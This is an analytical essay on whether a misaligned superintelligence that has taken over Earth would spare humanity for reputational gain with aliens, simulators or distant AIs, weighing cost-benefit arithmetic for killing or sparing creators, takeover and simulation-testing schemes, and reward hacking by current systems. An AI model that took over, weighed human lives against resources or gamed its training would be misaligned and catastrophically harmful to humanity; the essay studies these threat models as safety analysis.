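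A reputation helps cooperators find one another only if it separates those who follow the rules from those who don't. If every AI in a community had killed its creators, a rule that counted this as bad would give them all the same bad reputation. The community would do better to judge its members by how they treat one another. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that AIs could respect one another's property and ignore everyone else's.

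But a community can condemn an act without excluding everyone who has committed it. When Peña and colleagues assumed that players made no mistakes in acting and very few in judging, the only strategy that was stable in every kind of dilemma was a contrite one, in which players in bad standing cooperate to make amends. AIs that had killed their creators could likewise restore their reputations by cooperating later. An AI newly arrived from Earth may not have dealt with anyone else since, so observers might have only its treatment of humanity to judge it by.

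A community could also apply a double standard. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) models players who belong to groups and may use different rules to judge conduct towards insiders and outsiders. Favouring one's own group can then be stable, because refusing to help outsiders need not damage a player's reputation within the group. When Masuda required players to use the same rule for both, only cooperation with everyone survived.

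If alien AIs see themselves as one group and creators as another, an AI from Earth may not lose their respect by killing humans. Masuda's result for a single rule offers humans little protection, because all the groups in his model can help one another, but creators may have nothing to offer a superintelligence. AIs could then exclude them without losing anything.

These models assume frequent encounters and shared reputations, but civilizations may meet only once in hundreds of millions of years. An isolated observer can still apply Bayes' rule to the newcomer's record, and may need that record more because it has no other observers to consult.

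### Inspecting minds instead of records

If AIs can inspect one another's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, they may not need reputations. They add that if inspection proved too hard, AIs could redesign themselves so that others could easily see they were trustworthy, or two AIs could jointly oversee the construction of a third that both trusted to represent their interests.

Successful inspection would make the creators' fate nearly irrelevant. Suppose an inspection gives a result that is 99 times as likely for a reliable AI as for an unreliable one, and that this evidence is independent of how the AI treated its creators. An observer who started with a 0.5 probability that the AI is reliable would raise it to 0.99 from the inspection alone. With the original sparing rates, learning the creators' fate would change that to about 0.997 if the AI spared them and 0.987 if it killed them.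 If the inspection result were only twice as likely for a reliable AI, the figures would be about 0.86 and 0.61, so the creators' fate would still matter a great deal.

A defender of the reputational argument can reply that it is dangerous for an AI to let a stranger inspect its mind. The inspection could reveal what the AI wants, what it can do, and how to attack it. The stranger might be more advanced than it appears, and might display a trustworthy mind while a different mind makes its decisions. Living creators are evidence that outsiders can examine without access to the AI's mind.

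Inspection can also be dangerous for the inspector. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes telling aliens not to run or build anything described in a signal from Earth until they have verified that no malicious AI controls the planet. The fear is that the signal could contain a copy of the AI, which would take over whoever received it. A mind sent for inspection could be such a signal. An observer might study the mind without running it, but would have to be confident of recognizing a trap.

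Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humans couldn't take part in such arrangements, because they couldn't tell an honest design for a shared AI from one that would cheat them. The same could be true of an AI facing another that is a hundred million years more advanced. The stronger AI might easily read the weaker one's mind and have no use for its history. The weaker one couldn't trust anything the stronger one showed it, so it would have to judge the stronger one by its past treatment of others.

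The two AIs might solve the problem if each could prove facts about its mind without revealing the rest, or if they could meet through a third party that neither could corrupt. Superintelligences may well find such methods. But they would have to make contact and agree on a procedure first, and an observer may need to decide whether to prepare for war while the newcomer is still millions of light-years away. At that distance, the observer's only evidence may be the newcomer's past conduct.

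## Observers who would prefer a ruthless newcomer

An observer that wants only a reliable neighbour may give an AI no credit for sparing its creators, but it has little reason to think worse of the AI for doing so. Under the objection's fourth claim, sparing them could damage the AI's standing, but this requires some observers to prefer a ruthless newcomer.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what kind of superintelligence the powers already out there would want humanity to build. Some of his answers suggest that misaligned AIs might want another misaligned AI to join them, but it doesn't follow that they would want it to have killed its creators.

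### The cosmic host

Bostrom's "cosmic host" is the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligences, the builders of a simulation, or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, because the universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or people may be living in a simulation. The host's members could be at war, ignore one another, or act as one.

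Bostrom expects the host to welcome a cooperative newcomer, which could trade with its members and help uphold whatever order they have. It would probably not want a quarrelsome one. The host need not be kind to have these preferences, since AIs that had all killed their creators could still want trade and dislike quarrels.

### Whether alignment failures produce allies or rivals

In an appendix, Bostrom asks whether the host would want humanity to solve alignment before building superintelligence. One argument is that the host would have no reason to object either way, but Bostrom considers this very shaky. The argument depends on humanlike civilizations having built all the host's members, and on there being so many members that every goal humanity might give an AI already has a supporter. Humanity's AI would then be one more draw from the same distribution. Bostrom doubts this partly because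 some members may have other origins, and partly because the host's norms may reflect its members' power rather than their numbers. So even if most members killed their creators, the norms might not permit it.

He then considers a host made up mostly of misaligned AIs, as the objector assumes. Such AIs could in principle have any goal, but nobody understands misalignment well enough to rule out that nearly all alignment failures, on Earth and elsewhere, lead to the same one. In that case the host may well prefer humanity to fail at alignment, because the resulting AI would share its goal. This could be true even if having more resources always serves that goal better.

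If alignment failures can lead to several competing resource-hungry goals, the next failure may well produce a rival to the host. The host may then prefer that humans keep control of their AIs, even though it escaped its own makers.

Soares expects misaligned AIs to have varied goals. In a comment quoted by Matolcsi (2024) in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he imagines that one percent of humanity's possible futures end in paperclips, another percent in giant gold obelisks, and so on. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) argues that a powerful AI will tend to expand as far as it can unless somebody carefully designs it not to, so even a species of monks could start an extreme expansion by accident. If both views are right, a misaligned observer has good reason to fear another alignment failure, which would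 probably produce a resource-hungry AI with different goals.

### Dividing a hundred galaxies

Suppose an established AI meets a newcomer, and a hundred unclaimed galaxies lie between them. The established AI wants paperclips and values them equally no matter who makes them. If the two fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the war destroys a fifth of the galaxies.

| Newcomer | Galaxies of paperclips the established AI can expect |
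|---|---|
| Wants paperclips | 100 |
| Wants gold obelisks and is content with one galaxy | 99 |
| Wants as many obelisks as possible but agrees to an equal split | 50 |
| Wants as many obelisks as possible and fights | 40 |

If the established AI and the newcomer both want paperclips, it doesn't matter which of them gets which galaxy, and neither would start a war. The established AI could even be glad that the newcomer is ruthless, since destroying things to make room for paperclips serves them both. If the newcomer wants obelisks, its ruthlessness leads to a war instead of an equal split, and the established AI loses ten galaxies.

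An expansionist AI can therefore value its own ruthlessness and that of its probes without wanting a ruthless neighbour. Even if selection for expansion made most observers ruthless, it wouldn't give them a reason to like one another.

The established AI may have to form a preference before it knows what the newcomer wants. Suppose that a misaligned newcomer shares its goal with probability *q* and otherwise fights, while an aligned one would be content with one galaxy. It should hope for misalignment only if

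100*q* + 40(1 − *q*) > 99

which requires *q* to be above 98 percent. If an aligned newcomer would insist on thirty galaxies, the right-hand side falls to 70 and *q* need only exceed 50 percent. The case for a host that welcomes failures thus depends on how greedy aligned AIs are, as well as on how alike misaligned ones are.

Observers with broader sympathies could also object to a ruthless neighbour. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) considers aliens that value civilizations for their own sake. If such aliens doubted that a rapidly expanding civilization would change its ways, they might destroy it pre-emptively to protect other civilizations.

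### Why modest appetites may matter more than shared goals

Bostrom thinks the host plausibly cares more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what it aims for. Cooperativeness may depend partly on the AI's decision theory and partly on whether its goals are resource-satiable, meaning a modest share of resources would largely fulfil them. Human values seem quite satiable to him, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. An AI that valued galaxies in proportion to their number would be indifferent between the two, and would take the gamble if the chance rose to 1.1 percent.

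How an AI values additional galaxies affects when it goes to war. Suppose that a newcomer can have fifty galaxies by agreement, or fight with a 90 percent chance of winning all hundred intact. If it values galaxies in proportion to their number, it fights, because war gives it ninety on average. Now suppose that *x* galaxies give it *x* ÷ (*x* + 1) of its maximum possible satisfaction. The agreement is then worth 0.98 and the war 0.89, so it keeps the peace despite being the stronger side. A weaker neighbour could coexist with this AI without knowing what it wanted its galaxies for.

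*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) offers a hopeful explanation for why we see no aliens, in which old societies and super-AIs exist or have existed but don't colonize exhaustively. But the grabby aliens model explains the same observation without assuming such restraint.

Bostrom adds that it could be technically easier to give a superintelligence a satiable goal than to align it fully with what humans want. Humanity might therefore fail at alignment and still produce an AI that the host would accept. Such an AI would give up almost nothing it cared about by leaving its creators a planet. An observer that wants a neighbour with satiable goals should, if anything, prefer to find the creators alive.

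### When survivors would look bad

A host whose members all share one goal could draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose the host consists of paperclip maximizers and expects nine in ten newcomers to be maximizers too, and the rest to be aligned with their creators. All the aligned AIs spare their creators, and so do a fifth of the maximizers. A newcomer with living creators then has only a 64 percent chance of being a maximizer, while one that killed its creators is certain to be one. In this case, sparing humanity would damage an AI's standing with the host.

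But the host objects to the survivors only because they suggest that the newcomer has the wrong goal, and there are better ways to find out what an AI wants. If the newcomer has filled a thousand galaxies with paperclips, that is strong evidence that it values them, because an impostor would have to use most of its territory for something it didn't value. The newcomer could also explain that it kept humans alive in case it met someone who would object to killing them. A fellow maximizer should understand this, because the precaution protected paperclips.

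### Identical words and rival goals

Misaligned AIs may want things for themselves, in which case sharing a goal doesn't make them allies. Bostrom calls such values indexical, because what they refer to depends on who holds them. If every existing superintelligence wants high reward for itself, a new one with the same goal may do them little good. The existing superintelligences might prefer that humanity build an AI that wants them to get high reward.

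Some evidence suggests that training pushes AIs towards goals of this kind. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the answers to test cases directly into a program. It argues that misalignment in practice increasingly resembles "fitness-seeking", a family of motives aimed at doing well in training and evaluation.

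These motives can be extremely narrow. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes between an AI that wants reward for a whole training episode, one that wants reward only for its current action, and one that wants developers to deploy it. It calls actions "terminal allies" if they unconditionally work towards the same thing. In an AI that wants reward only for its current action, even two successive actions aren't terminal allies, so two such AIs from different galaxies would hardly be terminal allies either.

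If alien developers train their AIs in similar ways, the misaligned ones could end up with the same kind of goal and still be rivals across the universe. Even that much similarity is far from certain. Redwood Research also describes AIs that seek influence to pursue some further goal, and AIs with a jumble of motives that happen to produce good scores.

Matolcsi points out that an AI that cares only about its own survival or its reward signal gains little from an extra planet, so such a rival might not demand much. But an AI determined to protect its reward against every conceivable threat could want a lot of empty space around it, and it would see a newcomer with a history of extermination as a threat.

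### Norms among conquerors

Many rivals may still share norms, and an objector could suspect that conquerors would share norms that favor conquest. Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, argues that they wouldn't. He builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. For example, two people who must meet in Paris but can't communicate will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower.

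Critch asks what beings from all kinds of successful civilizations would say about stealing if each were trying to give the most common answer. He thinks they would call it bad, because norms against theft help groups survive at every scale. On this view, civilizations that rob one another are like thieves within a larger society, which could prosper through trade or be destroyed by conflict.

In the discussion of *Schelling Goodness*, a reader imagined a civilization in which one superintelligence has conquered its planet and directs countless lesser agents, shutting them down and reclaiming their resources whenever convenient. Such a civilization might think stealing is good, because waiting for permission wastes resources, or it might never consider the question. Another reader thought that, if influence depends on resources, Critch gave too little weight to "singletons that have eaten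 their planet of origin", where a singleton is a single power with nobody left to oppose it.

Many of the objector's misaligned observers would be singletons of this sort, so the complaint is serious. Critch also concedes that everyone could recognize an answer without acting on it. He recalls communities where people would have agreed on a survey that premarital sex was bad, although most of them were having it. But a singleton that takes whatever it likes within its own territory has no reason to let a neighbour take from it. Its habits might make it indifferent to the death of humanity without making it approve.

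### Killing as good news

An AI could have a reason to be ruthless that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. If it follows evidential decision theory, it may see killing its creators as a sign that it is the type of AI that survives.

Suppose that 60 percent of AIs are ruthless and 40 percent are restrained. Ruthless AIs kill their creators 90 percent of the time and have an 80 percent chance of surviving among other civilizations. Restrained AIs kill theirs 20 percent of the time and have a 50 percent chance of surviving. Then 76 percent of the AIs that kill their creators survive, compared with 55 percent of those that spare them. Killing doesn't improve any AI's chance of survival in this example, but learning that it had killed would be good news for an AI that doesn't know its own type, because it would then be more likely to be ruthless, and ruthless AIs survive more often.

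An AI that already knows its type learns nothing about it from how it treats humans. If it has examined its goals and found that it is ruthless, its chance of surviving is 80 percent whatever it does to humans. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence, because an agent that has already noticed its urge to act (the "tickle") learns nothing more by acting on it. A superintelligence is probably better than people at noticing its urges.

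The statistics might also favour restraint. If ruthless AIs tend to destroy one another, so that only 40 percent survive, an AI that spares its creators has a 48 percent chance of surviving, compared with 41 percent for one that kills them. An AI on Earth has never seen another AI survive or fail, so it would have to choose between these scenarios on theory alone. Neither scenario requires any observer to admire an AI that kills its creators, so the argument gives the AI a possible motive for killing but doesn't show that sparing humanity would harm its reputation.

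### Simulators that select for ruthlessness

An AI that has just taken over Earth cannot be sure that the planet is real. Turchin suggests that it may be in a simulation that tests its benevolence, and so should always behave as though an invisible peer controlled it. *Alignment by default* compares the chance of such a test with the share of its income the AI would give up by showing mercy. It borrows Yudkowsky's estimate that leaving a gap in a shell of solar collectors, so that sunlight still reached Earth, would take 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the AI's income. The chance that somebody is testing the AI's mercy may well be higher than that.

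One reader replied that the simulators might be testing the AI's willingness to kill instead. For example, they might be looking for the best way to get rid of humanity and plan to use whichever AI does it best. The simulators could also be misaligned themselves. *Our Reality* describes a hypothetical paperclip maximizer that simulates species like humans to get a large sample of superintelligences. Redwood Research mentions the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's speculation that an AI that has already taken over might use simulations to encourage other AIs to work towards takeover.

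Defenders of restraint tend to answer that an AI this uncertain should avoid doing anything irreversible. But uncertainty alone doesn't favour either choice. Let *p* be the chance that simulators will reward the AI for sparing its creators, *q* the chance that they will reward it for killing them, *V* the value of the reward, and *c* what the AI gives up by sparing them. It should spare them if

(*p* − *q*)*V* > *c*

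Matolcsi thinks the main loss might come from delay, and estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach. Suppose *c* is a hundred-millionth and the reward is worth as much as all those resources. If *p* is one in a million and *q* is zero, the AI expects to gain a hundred times what it gives up through mercy. If *q* is instead two in a million, with *p* unchanged, the AI should kill everyone, however small *c* is.

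The case for caution therefore requires a reason to think that *p* is larger than *q*. *Alignment by default* argues that hardly anyone would run a simulation to find AIs that kill their creators, and that in most other simulations the killing would be a by-product. Simulators who reward efficiency, for instance, might reduce an AI's reward only by the tiny amount that sparing humanity wastes. Even if such tests were a thousand times as likely as tests of mercy, that deduction would be trivial compared with the possible reward for mercy. But if only the most efficient AI is rewarded, the slightest waste could lose an AI the whole reward, and the test counts towards *q*.

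A better reason for caution is that the simulators are the AI's real creators. If they plan to release it or give it resources, they should worry about an AI that kills its apparent creators as soon as it can. Simulators that killed their own makers would have the same worry, and might be more aware of the danger. Simulators that want only the AI's ideas, or that trust themselves to contain it, wouldn't be worried. Those that want a representative sample of superintelligences have no obvious reason to reward an AI for killing its creators or for sparing them.

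Matolcsi accepts that an AI might find so many possible simulators that it ignores them all. He doubts this, because he thinks few are as likely as a successful human civilization that runs simulations to protect people elsewhere. This judgment and the argument about release both put *p* above *q* on the basis of what simulators probably want.

Sparing humanity also lets the AI choose differently later, but this helps only if it expects to learn more about the simulators before the test ends.

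## Whether a caring minority of observers is enough

Most of the observers an AI could meet may be indifferent to whether it spared its creators, but only the observers who react can affect its decision, because the others will treat it the same either way. Similarly, a restaurant may offer a vegetarian dish even if nearly all its customers eat meat, because the dish is little trouble to make and the few who order it might otherwise go elsewhere.

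A selfish AI should spare its creators if

Σ *pᵢgᵢ* > *c*

Here *pᵢ* is the chance of meeting an observer of type *i*, *gᵢ* is what the AI gains from that observer by having spared its creators (negative if it loses), and *c* is what the AI gives up by sparing them. Both *gᵢ* and *c* are fractions of the resources the AI could eventually control. For indifferent observers *gᵢ* is zero, so they add nothing to the sum however many there are. They matter only because they reduce the share of other kinds. If the share of observers that care falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, the expected gain falls fiftyfold, which changes the decision only if the gain was originally less than fifty times *c*.

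### What an AI gives up by sparing humanity

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually control. Nearly all of that would be lost through delay, because the AI would have to slow its industrial expansion while it moved people into shelters. After that, even giving humans their own star would use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources. Leaving the Earth intact would cause more delay, but he thinks it would probably still take less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, software copies of their brains, might take a trillionth.

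Christiano gives a similar range, from a billionth to a trillionth, in a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He puts a trillionth of humanity's present resources at about $100 a year. Soares raises a different risk, that people who have built one superintelligence might build another that threatens the first. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything this way would reduce the AI's expected resources by another billionth. Christiano thinks a moderately advanced civilization could get the risk below that level using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

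These figures apply to an AI that is already secure. If killing most people would raise an AI's chance of taking over by one percentage point, sparing them means giving up about 1 percent of everything it hopes to own. Matolcsi, who wants to reward AIs for mercy, accepts that his rewards wouldn't prevent killing for this reason. He expects that an AI wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason but might bomb the United States if this brought it closer to power. Competition between AIs could also lead them to kill people. Christiano considers it the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, since a lead of a few days could win one AI a much larger share of the total.

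Greenblatt attributes roughly 15 points of his 25 percent chance of extinction after an AI takeover to industrial expansion, 5 to the takeover itself, and 4 to AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. The figure for expansion is fairly low because he thinks an AI will probably have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. It might care about them itself, or others, such as aliens it eventually meets, might compensate it for sparing them. He guessed that compensation accounts for 60 percent of his view and the AI's own concern for 40 percent. He thinks most powerful beings may well have better uses for their resources, but that a tiny fraction of those beings could provide enough compensation.

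In a later comment, Greenblatt gave a 35 percent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that outsiders would offer the AI enough in trade to make this worthwhile, if it takes such deals seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. These outsiders include distant civilizations that the AI will never meet, so the chance that its neighbours alone would offer enough must be lower.

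### When one percent is enough

Suppose that sparing humanity costs an AI a billionth of its resources, that it has a 10 percent chance of ever meeting an observer, and that 1 percent of observers care. Its chance of meeting a caring observer is then one in a thousand, so it breaks even if the reward is a millionth of its resources:

0.1 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹

The reward has to be a thousand times what the AI gives up by sparing humanity, because the AI must spare humanity before it knows whether a caring observer will turn up. Even so, a reward of a millionth is a small concession between civilizations that might otherwise fight over their border. If caring observers would let the AI keep an extra 1 percent of its resources, it would break even if only one observer in a million cared.

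An AI that expands for long enough may also have several neighbours. If it has a dozen, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of caring, there is an 11 percent chance that at least one does. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, a reader asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo. The reader suggested that because there are more aliens, some of them might care even if the average one doesn't.

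But a small number of hostile observers can undo all this. Suppose that another 1 percent of observers punish mercy, perhaps because they take living creators as a sign that the AI has the wrong goal, and that the punishment is also a millionth of the AI's resources. The AI's expected gain is then

0.1 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ − 0.1 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 0

and it has given up a billionth for nothing. If hostile observers are half as common as caring ones and punish as heavily as the others reward, the reward must be two millionths for the AI to break even. The reputational argument therefore requires caring observers to outweigh hostile ones, and by enough to cover the cost of mercy.

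A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) compared such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. The usual reply to Pascal is that a different god might punish the same belief. The commenter thought a defender could perhaps show that more resources belong to beings who would trade for humanity's survival than to beings who want the opposite, but would find it much harder to show that the difference is large enough to justify the trouble of dealing with them.

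Greenblatt sees little reason for anyone to spend resources to have a powerless group killed, which suggests that hostile observers are rarer than caring ones. He mentions extortion as an exception. An AI could threaten to harm humans unless someone who cared about them paid it to stop, and he thinks this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. Caring observers who were known to give in to threats would therefore endanger humans.

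The AI's patience matters too. On the grabby aliens model, a civilization from Earth might not meet another for 200 million years. An AI that discounts the future by only one part in ten million per year would value a reward that distant at about one five-hundred-millionth of its full value. Hardly any caring minority could make up for that. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons a small motive might not save anyone. Another is that an AI might never get around to its smallest priorities, just as human organizations seldom get around to theirs.

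### Whether a billionth is really small

A billionth of the reachable universe is still enormous. One of Greenblatt's critics pointed out that if preserving the Earth means losing one galaxy in a billion, the AI loses a hundred billion stars. Another assumed that keeping one person comfortable takes a hundred times their body weight in matter, and estimated that an AI could use that matter to do as much computing in one second as all the computers now on Earth could do in about three billion years.

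Yudkowsky compares the sunlight that reaches Earth to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Each is about the same share of the total, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he is rich. Yudkowsky expects an AI with many goals to have at least one that it could always serve a little better with more energy, so it would never have sunlight to spare.

This is a strong argument against expecting a gift, but a weak one against expecting a trade. Arnault might well spend $77 on a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $170,000, since the chance is worth $170 on average. An AI whose goals can never be fully satisfied has good reason to take a similar bet, because it can use whatever it wins. If a billionth of its resources is one galaxy, the millionth in the earlier example is a thousand galaxies. A larger universe increases what the AI gives up and what it could win in the same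 proportion, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

An AI with satiable goals would give up its galaxy more easily, but it would have less use for a thousand more galaxies. It would respond better to an offer of safety. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought the right question was whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out.

### Why caring observers might not pay

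Yudkowsky adds that Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for a cookie, however much he enjoyed it, if he could buy one more cheaply elsewhere. Likewise, an observer that wants the universe to contain happy creatures could raise them in its own territory instead of giving an AI a thousand times the resources needed to keep humans alive. Soares similarly argues that kind civilizations can do most of their good with fewer resources in places where a friendly AI is already in charge. The observers that would trade for humanity's survival are those that care about these particular people or object to the loss of any existing species.

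Even these observers may have many species to help. Suppose an observer as rich as the AI spends a millionth of its resources on weaker beings, split equally among a thousand species. Each species gets a billionth, which is a thousandth of the reward needed in the earlier example. The observer might offer more in other ways, such as trading on better terms with an AI it trusts, but that depends on what it infers from the creators' survival as well as on its sympathy.

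An AI could also find a buyer who wants something else done with humans. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined aliens who care about humanity but would rather have a pristine copy in storage than a population that has spent millions of years in poor conditions. Others might want humans only as curiosities. The commenter doubted that rewards from such a varied market would often lead an AI to let people simply go on living. Greenblatt replied that he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that those humans would consider about as bad as death. He may be right about the buyers' intentions, but a well-meaning buyer could still prefer people in a form that those people wouldn't choose.

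Other bids may have nothing to do with humans. In the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal, Soares imagined an AI elsewhere offering two planets of paperclips in exchange for one planet of staples. A paperclip maximizer could accept this offer and still spare humanity, as long as it had planets left over. But if it receives more good offers than it has planets, it will spare humanity only if doing so is worth more to it than the best offer it would have to turn down. If that offer is worth twice what the AI could make of the planet itself, sparing humanity means giving up twice as much, so caring observers must provide twice the reward.

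### Rewards from civilizations that kept control

A caring minority could become more influential by creating encounters instead of waiting for them. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi proposes that any civilization that successfully aligns its AI should simulate many societies about to build AI, in simulations that would be good enough to fool an AI that had just taken over. To earn a reward, the simulated AI must leave people free on Earth, prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, and change its own code so that it can't harm humans later. It must do this before it is intelligent enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, while an AI that harms people can expect at most a server to run on.

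An AI that has just taken over the real Earth would not know whether it was in such a test. If it is, mercy gains it ten planets. If it isn't, mercy loses it one. It should therefore show mercy if the chance *q* of being in the test satisfies

10*q* > 1 − *q*

which means a chance of more than one in eleven, or about 9 percent. If delay costs the AI more than a planet, Matolcsi thinks the reward could rise to match, since many people would give up a ten-millionth of humanity's future resources to stop an AI killing everyone they know.

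Very few civilizations would have to take part. Suppose that for every thousand real takeovers, one civilization runs a hundred of these simulations. An AI that considers itself equally likely to be in any of these 1,100 situations is exactly at the threshold. If each reward is a ten-millionth of the civilization's resources, ten times what the AI would lose by waiting a year, the hundred rewards together take a hundred-thousandth of those resources.

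Soares thinks the number of simulations is irrelevant, and that an AI that cares about the outside world will compare what all the AIs in its position would gain and lose. Both methods give the same result in this example. If each of the thousand real AIs loses a hundred-millionth of its resources by showing mercy, together they lose a hundred-thousandth of one civilization's resources, which equals the total reward.

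One of Matolcsi's readers suggested that an AI that had killed everyone might run its own simulations of younger versions of itself and reward them for killing everyone too. If humanity had little chance of keeping control, such AIs would have far more resources for this than human survivors would. Matolcsi answered that the rewards take more resources than the simulations. Many people would give several planets to save one Earth, but an AI that values every planet equally gains nothing by giving away more planets than the killing frees up.

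The survivors also might not keep Matolcsi's pledge to reward the AI, since they would no longer be in danger. A critic compared the pledge to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which an adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought that an adult who had solemnly promised a hundred-millionth of the fortune would usually keep the promise. Even if the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that the simulators will reward it, it should still show mercy when the chance of being in the test is above one in six.

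### Too few survivors and too many to save

Soares's main objection is that the survivors may have too few resources to provide for everyone who failed. He used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split the universe into branches, with each outcome happening in some of them. Suppose that humanity needed 75 coin tosses to go its way to keep control. The branches where it succeeded would make up only one part in 2⁷⁵ of the total. If the reachable universe has 10²² stars, the survivors could give away all of them and still provide only about a quarter of a star for each branch that failed.

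Greenblatt doubted the margin could be so wide. He supposed that Soares's existence lowers the chance of an AI takeover by at least one in ten billion, and pointed out that whether a particular person is born can depend on very little quantum randomness. If so, far fewer than 75 coin tosses could change the outcome in a noticeable fraction of branches. Soares agreed that 75 would probably be enough if the tosses had begun fifty years ago, but guessed that a doomed humanity would need more if they began today.

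Matolcsi thinks the survivors needn't be closely related to the people they save, since any civilization that had similar doubts about its own AI might make the same offer. Soares replied that including more civilizations that could help also means including more failed ones that need help. If distant civilizations offered more than any aliens nearby, his best guess was that they would be "some alien coalition of kind distant trade partners", acting out of charity rather than in return for a human promise.

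Greenblatt had suggested mutual insurance between civilizations instead, and Soares summarized the arithmetic for a premium of a millionth of a survivor's resources. If one civilization in a thousand survives, each failed civilization's share of the fund is about a billionth. If the AI that controls the failed civilization demands a thousand times the value of what it provides, to cover distance and other difficulties, the creators end up with a trillionth of the AI's resources. That would cover Greenblatt's estimate for uploads, but a full billionth for people with bodies is a thousand times more. To provide a billionth, the survivors would have to pay a premium of a thousandth.

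The scheme also fails if civilizations like Earth all lose control together. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely. Even in the worst tenth of the cases where humanity fails, he guessed that 30 percent of civilizations that now look about equally competent would succeed. Soares also doubted the scheme because a competent civilization might find better insurance at home, for example by guarding against a small group of its own members launching a dangerous AI. He also worried that aliens might give the humans they rescued the wrong thing, such as complete freedom and a budget of wishes, which many people might not survive.

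### Selling stored minds

Soares thinks an AI is more likely to kill people and sell scans of their brains to nearby aliens than to spare them for the sake of distant insurers. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he agreed it was plausible that a kind buyer would then revive the people and give them somewhere to live, although he hadn't thought much about whether this was more likely than oblivion.

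The AI may have less reason to keep people alive if it can sell scans of them instead. Suppose scans take a trillionth of the AI's resources and living people take a billionth, and nine in ten caring observers would offer as much for the scans as for living people. Keeping people alive would then earn the AI more only from the remaining tenth. In the earlier example, these observers would have to offer about a hundred-thousandth of the AI's resources instead of a millionth, because the AI is ten times less likely to meet one of them.

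The AI's losses under the two options may be closer than this. Greenblatt thinks most of the loss under either option comes from the delay while the AI gathers people up to scan them or put them in shelters. If that is right, even a few observers who insist on living humans could be enough to keep people alive. An AI that has only just taken over might also be unable to scan billions of brains, and would have to keep people alive until it could.

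A person whose scan survives is in a very different position from one whose life the AI spared. The AI might sell the same scan to several buyers, or find none for a billion years. The copy might wake in a zoo, or with its mind altered by its new owner. Greenblatt counts scanning someone without consent as death unless that person would accept it on reflection. He also counts a copy as dead if nobody ever runs it. He expects an AI with any motive to run the copies would do so, because running some of them would take so few resources.

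One of Greenblatt's readers thought that many people, especially those who believe in an afterlife, would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think such possibilities should reassure anyone. In a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare humanity to someone about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might just manage to save them, but they would be paralysed from the neck down.

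## Choices shared with distant AIs that are never met

A neighbour or a simulator can reward an AI for sparing its creators only after learning that it did. But an AI may have another reason to spare them, even if nobody ever finds out. In a large enough universe, other AIs face the same decision in places that no signal from Earth will ever reach. If an AI expects them to reason much as it does, it can treat its own choice as evidence of theirs, and so prefer the choice it would like all of them to make.

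This idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), does not depend on an observer, but a version of the objection still applies. If most of the AIs facing that decision are misaligned, they may gain nothing from a rule that protects creators, even if they all followed it.

### How one choice can be evidence of another

Suppose two copies of a program run in separate rooms, and each must either keep £1 or give £3 to the other. Whatever the other copy does, each is £1 better off keeping the money. But the copies are identical, so they will do the same thing, and each can expect to get £3 if it gives and only £1 if it keeps. Evidential and functional decision theory both recommend giving. Causal decision theory, on its usual reading, recommends keeping, because neither copy can affect the other's choice.

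Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extended this reasoning from copies to civilizations. Modern physics suggests that the universe is far larger than the part anyone can reach, and perhaps infinite, so it probably contains many agents that make decisions in similar ways but have different values. If one of these agents takes the others' values into account, that is evidence that the others do the same for it.

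Such agents can gain from cooperating even though nothing passes between them. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and a distant one wants obelisks, and each region adds to either goal the square root of the share of its resources spent on that goal. If each AI serves only its own goal, each goal scores 1. If both split their resources equally, each goal scores √0.5 in each region, or about 1.41 in total. An AI doesn't have to help the same agents that help it. If it adopts a general policy of helping others, that is evidence that similar agents have adopted the same policy, and some of them can help it.

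In evidential cooperation, agents don't have to check that others cooperated. The FAQ *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* contrasts this with acausal trade, in which agents bargain by predicting or simulating one another and usually want to verify that the other side is cooperating.

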